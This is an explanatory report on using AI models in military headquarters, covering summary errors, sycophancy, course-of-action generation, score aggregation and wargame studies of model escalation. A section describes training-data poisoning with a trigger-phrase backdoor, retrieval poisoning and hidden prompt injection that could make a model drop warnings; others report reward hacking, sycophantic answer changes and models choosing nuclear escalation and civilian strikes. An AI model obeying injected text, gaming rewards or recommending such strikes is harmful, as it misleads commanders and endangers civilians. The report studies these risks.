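Models also add material. In *From Single to Multi* (2025), Catarina Belém and colleagues asked five models to summarise what several documents had in common on a given topic. On average, up to 75% of the content of a model's summary was counted as hallucinated because it did not match the correct answer. That figure overstates how much the models invented, since many of the errors were vague generalities or failures to follow the instructions. The more worrying result for an intelligence analyst is that GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44% of the time when the documents contained nothing on the topic.

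Just as a summary can change "may" to "is", a summary of a scientific paper can turn a finding about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for this error. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models to be accurate tended to make the problem worse, so a headquarters is unlikely to fix its summaries by adding "be accurate" to the instructions.

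Readers also judge a summary's reliability by its style. Mark Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence but did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's accuracy better. This supports ICD 203's requirement to use probability words, provided that a real estimate determines which word the model uses.

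Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is the fault closest to Moore's example. Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, reported in its *Phare* benchmark (2025) that some models became up to 15% worse at correcting false claims when users stated them confidently. It also found that telling models to answer briefly reduced some models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. Both conditions are common in a headquarters, because officers often sound sure of themselves and commanders tend to want short answers.

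In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Most of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in about 15% of all cases the model changed to a wrong answer. The researchers did not test summaries, so the size of the effect in summaries is unknown.

The closest thing to a military trial is an informal test by Johansson and Riihonen (2025), reported in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. They gave Microsoft Copilot a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. Copilot summarised them well and kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. But when they asked again on another day which military documents were worth summarising, Copilot gave a different list for no apparent reason. They did not score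 the summaries or count lost warnings, and three documents are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

The errors described so far can happen without any interference, but an opponent who knows that a model reads the reports can also try to influence the summary.

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in the data that a model learns from or searches. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested the poisoning of training data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every model they tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The behaviour was a harmless one, producing gibberish in response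 to a trigger phrase, and nobody knows whether the result holds for much larger models or subtler behaviours.

An attacker can poison the documents that a system searches without access to the model's training. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions, and the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. The many genuine documents offered little protection because the search passed only a few texts to the model, and the false ones were among them.

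Prompt injection means putting text in a document so that a model treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found such text in 17 research papers by authors from 14 institutions, who had used white or tiny letters to instruct AI reviewers to praise the papers. Hidden text in a captured file or on a website could similarly make a model leave a warning out of its summary, and an officer who opened the document might see nothing wrong with it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that engineers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

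In ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part*, an interview that Accenture sponsored, Bharat Patel counts poisoned data among an adversary's tools, alongside camouflage and electronic warfare. Patel leads AI and data work for Accenture's defence business. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, expects engineers to eliminate hallucinations eventually but thinks bad data will always be a problem, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026). He thinks trained people are the best way to detect it. That works for a false claim about a ship that somebody can go and check, but less well for a document that the summary leaves out.

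### Finding and checking material

Models can also summarise better than people do. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2024) describes a study in which ten doctors compared summaries by the best model with summaries by medical experts. They rated the model's summary as equally good in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in 19%. The source texts were mostly short ones about a single patient, written by professionals who were trying to be accurate. Intelligence analysts work with many documents, including some written by people who are lying.

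Sorting a large collection is closer to what a headquarters needs. In 2025 the British government's Consult tool grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Reading every response at two minutes each would have taken about 1,670 hours. The checking still took eleven times as long as the sorting. A commander with half an hour would have time for a proportionate check only if the software finished in two and a half minutes.

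How a model presents its findings affects how well people can check them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% when they read passages retrieved by a search, and 74% when they read a model's explanation, which was also quicker. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who had no help on the same claims.

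Retrieved passages therefore brought almost all the benefit and misled people less when the model was wrong. For the Chinese ship, this would have meant using the chatbot to find the lines of the manifest and the intercepted messages that seemed to matter, then showing the originals to someone who could recognise nuclear equipment.

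## Generating and comparing courses of action

A commander who has a summary of what is happening still has to work out what to do about it. A staff might write two or three courses of action in half an hour, while software can write hundreds. Most of the work then becomes checking the options and choosing between them.

Programs produce options in three main ways. An optimiser searches for the best use of limited resources within fixed rules. A simulator tests plans in a model of the battlefield and keeps those with good outcomes. A language model drafts options in words, much as an officer would. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose combining hand-written rules with several kinds of AI in one system that would support planning from the first analysis of the mission to the final choice. They note that few evaluations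 of complete systems are public, because armed forces keep the details secret.

### Assigning interceptors to missiles

The weapon-target assignment problem is a standard case for optimisation. For a defender who has to share out interceptors among incoming missiles, the formula is:

expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the damage that missile i would do if it got through, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such interceptors the defender fires at it. The product Π, taken over all interceptor types, is the chance that every interceptor fired at the missile misses. The sum Σ adds up the expected damage from all the missiles. The software searches for the whole numbers xᵢⱼ that minimise this total without using more interceptors than the defender has. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure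 Protection* (2026) gives the attacker's version, which maximises expected damage.

Suppose three missiles are heading for a port, an air base and a warehouse, where they would do 60, 40 and 10 points of damage. The defender has four interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. A missile has a 30% chance of surviving one interceptor and a 9% chance of surviving two.

| Fired at port missile | Fired at air base missile | Fired at warehouse missile | Expected loss |
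|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 24.6 |

The best plan lets the third missile hit the warehouse. That result depends on the warehouse's value of 10 points, which, like the inputs to a threat score, is somebody's judgement. If the warehouse were worth 13 points, an interceptor sent there would save 9.1, more than the 8.4 that the second interceptor saves at the air base, and the second plan in the table would be the best.

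When interceptors are identical, software can find the best plan by assigning them one at a time, each to the missile where it saves the most. This method can fail badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose a long-range interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile worth 60 points and an 80% chance of stopping one worth 50. A short-range interceptor has an 80% chance against the first missile and only 10% against the second. The method assigns the long-range interceptor to the first missile, where it saves the most, and leaves an expected loss of 51 points. Swapping the two interceptors reduces the expected loss to 22.

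Checking every plan is impractical for large attacks. Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to ten missiles in 10²⁰ ways, even if every interceptor must be fired. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with showing that this assignment problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Software under time pressure may therefore have to settle for a good plan without proof that it is the best.

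*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) distinguishes static versions of the problem, in which nothing changes, from dynamic ones, which update the assignment between rounds of firing. If the defender in the first example fires one interceptor at each of the two more dangerous missiles, sees what happens and then uses its other two interceptors, the expected loss falls from 19 to about 10. Waiting to see the results takes time that the defender may not have. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) adds the interceptors' flight to the problem, because the best assignment depends on how each interceptor can manoeuvre and the best manoeuvre depends on the assignment.

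The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. If they miss because the radar is tracking a decoy, two will miss together, and firing the second leaves the chance of a hit at 70% instead of raising it to 91%. Treating these misses as independent is the same error as counting three copies of an informant's story as three reports.

### Simulation and language models

An optimiser needs a formula that defines success, and few ground battles have one. A simulator can instead run a plan many times and record how each run ends. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The program controls a squad of about ten soldiers attacking an enemy squad of the same size in a digital copy of a training village.

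The rewards determine what kind of plan it learns. Destroying the enemy squad adds 5 points and losing the friendly squad subtracts 5. Each enemy death adds 0.45 and each friendly death subtracts 0.50. An attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of ten friendly soldiers therefore scores 5 points, before small adjustments for movement, while a squad that holds back until time runs out scores about zero. A commander might well prefer the second result. Although the setting is a village, none of the eight events in the reward scheme concerns civilians.

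A system in training can also exploit a carelessly designed reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Corbett's scheme gives 0.002 points for a decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy and deducts 0.0008 for one that takes it farther away. If the squad spent 5,000 decisions alternately stepping forwards and backwards, it would gain about 3 points without fighting. Designers who notice this can correct it by making the two amounts equal.

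Corbett is meant to return results within six hours on a computer that costs about $5,000. The prototype leaves out vehicles, artillery and aircraft, and its squads cannot send scouts ahead. In early tests, it could move a simulated squad along a route that the user had drawn.

More detailed simulation would still depend on a guess about the enemy. Park and colleagues warn that manoeuvre plans may fail if they are based on a wrong prediction of the enemy's course of action. At the fictional headquarters, a plan to stop the drones might succeed in 95 of 100 runs because every run sends them down the same road. If the drones are only 60% likely to take that road, and the plan always fails when they don't, its overall chance of success is 57%.

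*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) used simulation to search for better starting positions for a ground attack. In some scenarios, the search was fast enough to help during the fighting. For slower cases, the paper suggests showing the best plan found so far while the search continues. It does not resolve how to group the resulting plans so that a decision-maker can understand them.

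A language model can suggest courses of action without a formula or a simulator. Asked about the merchant ship, it might suggest requesting an inspection from the country where the ship is registered, an option that nobody had entered into the optimiser. But it might also suggest sending the squadron to watch the launchers and then the drones when the aircraft have fuel for only one of them. Ten options from a language model may also be the same idea in different words, and the model may lean towards escalation. It would be sensible for the language model to suggest options and for ordinary software to check fuel, distance and crew hours, although the software would catch only violations of rules that somebody has written down.

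### Which parts of an air campaign software can plan

The 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes involves very different kinds of work, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a different use of software for each stage. The table shows when each stage takes place, in hours before the day of flying begins.

| Stage | Hours before flying | Proposed use of software |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72–60 | Outside the study |
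| Choosing targets | 60–36 | Keep one current list that every command can see |
| Choosing weapons | 48–18, together with allocation | Collect the facts and leave the choice to planners |
| Allocating aircraft, crews and tankers | 48–18, together with weapons | Calculate the schedule |
| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times |

Allocation suits automation best because its constraints are explicit and a program can check the result against them. Once planners have chosen the missions, software has to find a schedule that gives each one an aircraft, a qualified crew and fuel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this with the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day. Writing the orders also suits automation because it is mostly tedious detail in a rigid format.

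Choosing a weapon is harder to automate because the right bomb for a building depends on whether the commander wants to close it for a week, put it out of use permanently or destroy what is inside. According to the study, experienced people are likely to keep choosing the weapons and planning each mission in detail. Software can show them what is available so that they don't have to call individual squadrons.

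When staff move a building to the list of places not to strike, a command with an old copy of the target list may still attack it. A shared, current list would prevent this, but it would not have protected the school at Minab, where the correction never reached the main database.

The proposal would also make late changes easier. The target list now closes 36 hours before flying starts. Adding a target after that may mean taking an aircraft from another mission. That mission then needs a replacement aircraft, which needs a different tanker, and so on through the plan. Software could work through these consequences and offer planners several ways to make the change. The separate process for urgent targets can't handle dozens of changes, because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for it.

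According to the study's forecast, allocation would take a few hours instead of the 12 to 18 implied by a 2005 Air Force dissertation, but nobody has built the complete tool. If allocation fell from 18 hours to 3 and writing the orders from 6 hours to 1, the cycle would still take 52 hours, because these changes don't shorten the time spent setting objectives and choosing targets and weapons, or the 12 hours between finishing the orders and the start of flying.

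The comparison with parcel companies also has limits, some of which the study acknowledges. UPS does not operate under fire, and it knows where its vans and drivers are. It also learns by evening which parcels arrived, whereas an air force may wait days to find out whether a strike worked. Unlike delivery addresses, an air force's targets may also move to avoid being hit.

### The experiment at Nellis

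The best-known evidence that software can write good options comes from DASH 3 (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a US Air Force experiment held in downtown Las Vegas in September 2025. The team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect American air and space forces, led the experiment at the unclassified site of a partner Air Force unit, the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's account. Six companies and one in-house team brought software, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to other bases.

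| | Time to produce options | Share judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Best software | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

Henley does not report who judged the options, what criteria they used, how many options there were or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds only that the Air Force did the evaluation. According to War on the Rocks, "viable" essentially meant that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan could meet that standard and still be a bad idea, for example because it would provoke a wider war.

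The makers of the tool that reached 97% had also prepared its data. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the company had "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material. The people received the same briefing and had to remember its roughly 20 pages under pressure, from the commander's intent to tables of missile performance. Ohlund said the best tools retained everything, while people often forgot or misremembered figures. Part of the 49-point gap may therefore come from clean, readily available data, which would help human planners too.

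The organisers also deliberately made the task hard for the human participants by giving them unfamiliar problems involving several services, putting them under stress and allowing them one hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Such conditions occur in war, so the result is relevant, but the 48% success rate is weak evidence of how well experienced planners do their usual work.

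Comparing the best tool with typical people also favours the software. If all seven teams' tools had a true success rate of 90% and each produced 30 options, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would score 97% or better. The Air Force could settle this by publishing every team's result or by retesting the winning tool on new problems.

The speed advantage is much harder to dispute. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying the software was up to 90% faster, which would reduce 19 minutes to just under two. The figure of less than a minute may therefore come from a different tool or task. Either time is short enough for a headquarters with half an hour. But Ohlund said none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and that writing options is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. A participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about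 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

An earlier experiment in the series, DASH 2, produced weaker options. People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The later experiment didn't fully test this weakness, because its simulation could not include weather and the organisers added events such as closed airfields by hand.

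The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy in DASH 2 as on par with people's. It adds that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These statements can both be true because people also make unworkable plans. Such a large gain from one adjustment suggests that the errors had a common cause, which makes them easier for programmers to fix but also means that many options could fail together.

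Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A planner who took one minute to check each solution would need five hours for a single problem. Even a short list needs checking. If each option has a 97% chance of being viable, independently of the others, a list of ten contains at least one unworkable option about a quarter of the time.

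The Air Force has continued the series. After an event in May 2026, Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions but the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, ExecutiveGov's account of a later event, concentrates on the operators' workload and how quickly the military can acquire such tools. A fairer comparison would give experienced planners the same cleaned data and have judges score all the options without knowing who or what produced them.

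### How weights choose the winner

After removing the unworkable options, the staff has to compare the rest. Suppose two remain for the merchant ship. Boarding it now scores 9 out of 10 on speed and 3 on avoiding escalation. Shadowing it while asking the country of registration for permission to inspect scores 4 on speed and 8 on avoiding escalation. The staff multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each option.

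| Weights (speed, avoiding escalation) | Board now | Shadow and ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

The recommendation changes although every fact about the ship is the same. The two options tie when the weights are equal, so the choice depends on whether speed matters slightly more or slightly less than avoiding escalation. Few commanders could say whether 0.55 or 0.45 reflects their view. If the software shows only "Board now: 6.3", the commander will not know that the recommendation depends on such a small difference in weights.

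The advantages of weighted scoring are that the staff must state what it values and anyone can repeat the calculation with other weights. In this example, the commander would learn more from being told that the recommendation changes at equal weights than from the totals. Weights inside a program that generates plans are harder to see. If Corbett's rewards steer such a program away from cautious plans during training, the commander cannot recover those plans by changing the weights on the final list.

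The way software scales the scores can matter as much. Many programs rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10. With weights of 0.55 for speed and 0.45 for avoiding escalation, boarding then beats shadowing by 5.5 to 4.5. If the staff adds the option of doing nothing for a week, which scores 0 on speed and 9 on avoiding escalation, rescaling then gives boarding 5.5, shadowing 6.2 and waiting 4.5. The winner has changed because the staff added an option that came last. Fixed scales, on which a 4 for speed always means the same number of hours, prevent this.

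### Hard limits and undominated options

A total also lets a very good score make up for a terrible one. With speed weighted at 0.55, a boarding plan that scored 10 on speed and 1 on avoiding escalation would total 5.95 and still beat shadowing. If a commander considers that risk unacceptable however fast the plan is, the right tool is a hard limit, such as a minimum score of 4 for avoiding escalation. The software applies the limit first and compares only the remaining options.

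Hard limits work well for absolute requirements, such as having enough fuel to return. They work less well for matters of degree, such as escalation, because they can remove an option that scores 3.9 and keep one that scores 4.0, although nobody can measure escalation that precisely. Strict limits may also eliminate every option. The software should then show which limit excluded each one, so that the commander can decide whether to relax it.

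Another approach avoids weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The software removes the dominated options and shows the rest.

| Option | Speed | Avoiding escalation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board now | 9 | 3 | Undominated |
| Inspect at the next port | 6 | 5 | Undominated |
| Shadow and ask | 4 | 8 | Undominated |
| Fire warning shots | 5 | 3 | Dominated by boarding |

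Whatever weights the staff use, the port inspection never has the highest weighted total. At equal weights it scores 5.5, while boarding and shadowing both score 6, and at any other weights one of those two leads it by more than half a point. A commander who wants to avoid a low score on either criterion might still reasonably choose the inspection, but a program that shows only the highest total would hide this compromise.

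The same method applies to the interceptors if the defender wants to save some for later. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* treats the cost of the weapons as a second objective and looks for the set of undominated plans, known as the Pareto frontier. In the earlier example, firing four interceptors leaves an expected loss of 19, firing five leaves 12 and firing six leaves 8.2. Whether to fire the sixth depends on what threats might arrive later, so it makes sense to show the commander all three figures.

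With many options and criteria, however, removing the dominated options still leaves too many. If 300 options had random, unrelated scores, about 6 would remain with two criteria and about 21 with three. The staff would still have to choose which to put before the commander. They could pick a few that differ clearly and keep the full list available, but their choice would again influence the decision.

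### Three advisers and one ship

Headquarters often ask several advisers, and software can likewise combine the answers of several AI models. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) why majority voting, which seems a natural way to combine answers, can go wrong when the questions are connected.

Suppose three advisers agree that the navy should board the ship only if it carries weapons parts and boarding is safe. They answer as follows.

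| | Does it carry weapons parts? | Is boarding safe? | Should the navy board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Third adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for boarding and still rejects boarding, an inconsistency known as the discursive dilemma. A program that takes a vote on each condition and then applies the rule will recommend boarding, while one that takes a vote on the final recommendations will advise against it. A commander who receives only the result cannot tell that the program's design determined it.

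List and Pettit proved that other procedures share this flaw with majority voting. On connected questions like these, no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers if it treats all advisers equally, accepts any consistent set of answers from each of them, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.

Asking advisers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each "yes" in the first two columns means 90%, each "no" means 20%, and each adviser treats the two conditions as independent. Averaging the answers on each condition and multiplying the averages gives a 44% chance that both conditions hold. Averaging the three advisers' own estimates for both conditions together gives 39%. If the commander's rule were to board at 40% or above, the first method would lead to boarding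 and the second would not.

Which method is better depends on the mistake the commander most wants to avoid. Suppose each adviser is right on each condition 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the ship carries parts and boarding is safe, voting on the conditions leads to boarding 61% of the time, compared with a little under half the time for voting on the recommendation. If the ship carries parts but boarding is dangerous, voting on the conditions leads to boarding 17% of the time and voting on the recommendation 11%. Voting on the conditions therefore suits cases where letting the cargo through would be worse than a failed boarding.

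### What Arrow's theorem means for several models

Combining rankings causes a related problem. Suppose one AI model ranks boarding first, then shadowing, then waiting. A second ranks shadowing first, then waiting, then boarding, and a third ranks waiting first, then boarding, then shadowing. Two of the three models rank boarding above shadowing, two rank shadowing above waiting, and two rank waiting above boarding. The majority ranking is therefore circular, and the recommendation depends on the order in which the options are compared. If software compares boarding with shadowing and then compares the winner with waiting, it will recommend waiting. If it starts with shadowing and waiting, it will recommend boarding.

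The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The second is that the group's order of two options must depend only on how the individuals rank those two. The third is that no single individual's ranking may always determine the group's.

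When software merges several models' advice, the choice of merging rule can change the recommendation even if the models' answers stay the same. The designers should therefore record the rule and test whether another reasonable rule gives a different result, and the commander should know if it does.

When most models rank the options in the same order, there is no circle to resolve. The theorem doesn't show that combining advice is useless or usually produces a circle. A committee of generals faces the same limits, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer human judgement to AI.

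Some of Arrow's conditions also matter less here than in an election, because AI models have no claim to equal influence as citizens do. If one model has a much better record on questions about ships, always following it may be the best policy, even though this breaks the rule against a single decider. The theorem also applies only to rankings. Scores on a common scale provide more information, and averaging them can produce a consistent order. This works only if an 8 from one model means the same as an 8 from another, which the designers would have to check against past cases.

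Whether the ship carries weapons parts is also a question of fact, so voting can help to find the right answer. Three independent models that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. If all three learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. Such models would rarely produce a discursive dilemma or a voting cycle, and a commander could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

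When the advisers disagree, knowing where they differ can be more useful than any merged answer. In the ship example, the second adviser doubts that boarding is safe and the third has doubts about the cargo. The commander could ask the navy about the boarding party and have a specialist read the manifest, and might find that one doubt is easy to settle.

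## How language models advise in simulated crises

A language model that drafts courses of action may be biased towards some kinds of action. If it is biased towards escalation (raising the intensity or scope of a conflict), the commander's options will be more aggressive than the facts justify. Nobody can safely test this in a real crisis, so researchers describe an invented crisis to a model and record what it recommends.

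Later researchers have built on the methods of two experiments from 2024, although newer models have replaced all the ones tested. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight invented countries. Most of the five models tested escalated, and in rare cases the conflict ended in nuclear use. Even in games that began peacefully, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues put models and 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many points, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

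### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

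| Highest level a model reached, as a share of its 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use (on the battlefield) or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). This figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon, because he counted any move that scored 450 or more as tactical use, on a scale the models did not see. A threat of strategic attack scores 850, so a side that made the threat but fired nothing would also be counted. In one game, Claude explained that this threat would create pressure while staying "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, uses the same percentage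 for signalling, which includes alerts and threats.

The evidence that the models seldom backed down is clearer. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options in the tournament. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The figure for all-out war also needs correcting. Payne's program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents, and this happened at least once in 86% of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of battlefield strikes in the other. Only Gemini started an all-out war deliberately, and only once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this two-to-one ratio and questions the accident rule. Accidents could only raise the level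 of violence, so the rule pushed the games toward escalation. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly describes the accidents as choices by the models that went beyond their own reasoning.

### Strikes on civilian targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the 2024 game of invented countries to study which targets models choose. Six countries, all run by the same model, fought an air conflict for 14 turns, and each could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on purely civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on dual-use sites such as a power station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each model played 30 games.

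| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Each game has 252 actions, because six countries each take three actions on each of 14 turns. A program that picked at random would have hit civilian sites 42 times, so all three models mostly avoided them. But the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilian sites, and even at Gemini's rate of about one such attack in 280 actions, a busy planning staff would eventually receive a proposal for an illegal strike.

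The strikes also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall used records of past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from each type of strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average estimate for strikes on civilian and dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Asking a model a single question would not reveal this trend. However, the game doesn't show whether the models became more careless or were reacting to a worsening war.

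Drinkall also set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes. Gemini hit dual-use sites 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, but few of the other regional differences were significant. Drinkall ran only ten games per model in each region and could easily have missed a moderate bias.

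### Asking the same question again

If a model gives different advice on the same facts an hour later, a commander has little reason to rely on either answer. The largest test of this consistency is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country that the model advised and some of the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

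The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models seem far more restrained than in Payne's tournament, but the results are not directly comparable because Payne recorded the highest level of escalation in a whole game, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Even if each move is unlikely to be extreme, a game with many moves can still include one that is.

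All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time, so this figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. More seriously, on 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened on 13% of the prompts for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek.

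An officer who asks a model a question only once cannot see how much its answers vary. If the model threatens nuclear force one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the threat, and five runs have a 33% chance of missing it. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. A less random setting would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

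Changing the order of the answers had little effect on the escalation questions. Order mattered more when models had only two choices, to cooperate on arms control or not. The researchers shuffled the two answers each time, but Llama still picked whichever was listed second 65% of the time.

Changing the country had a larger effect. With the same scenario text, models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and policies. In one follow-up test, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier CSIS and Scale AI test, found that older models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States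 and Britain. The two tests measured different things, but together they suggest that a staff cannot correct for national bias with one fixed adjustment.

Officers usually ask for advice in sentences rather than choosing from a list. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) asked five models open questions about a crisis and scored how much their answers differed in meaning. All five models' answers differed by much more than phrasing, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, because fewer responses made sense. An officer who asks "What should we do about the ship?" might therefore get less consistent advice than one who asks "The ship has ignored two radio calls. What should we do next?"

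The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An alliance whose staffs work in different languages could receive different advice from the same software.

### What pushes a model towards force

One explanation for why models escalate is the text they learn from. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they calm a crisis, and that models pick up this emphasis. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie make a similar argument in War on the Rocks. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training two otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text. It also cannot by itself explain why the same model behaves differently from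 game to game, since the model's training stays the same.

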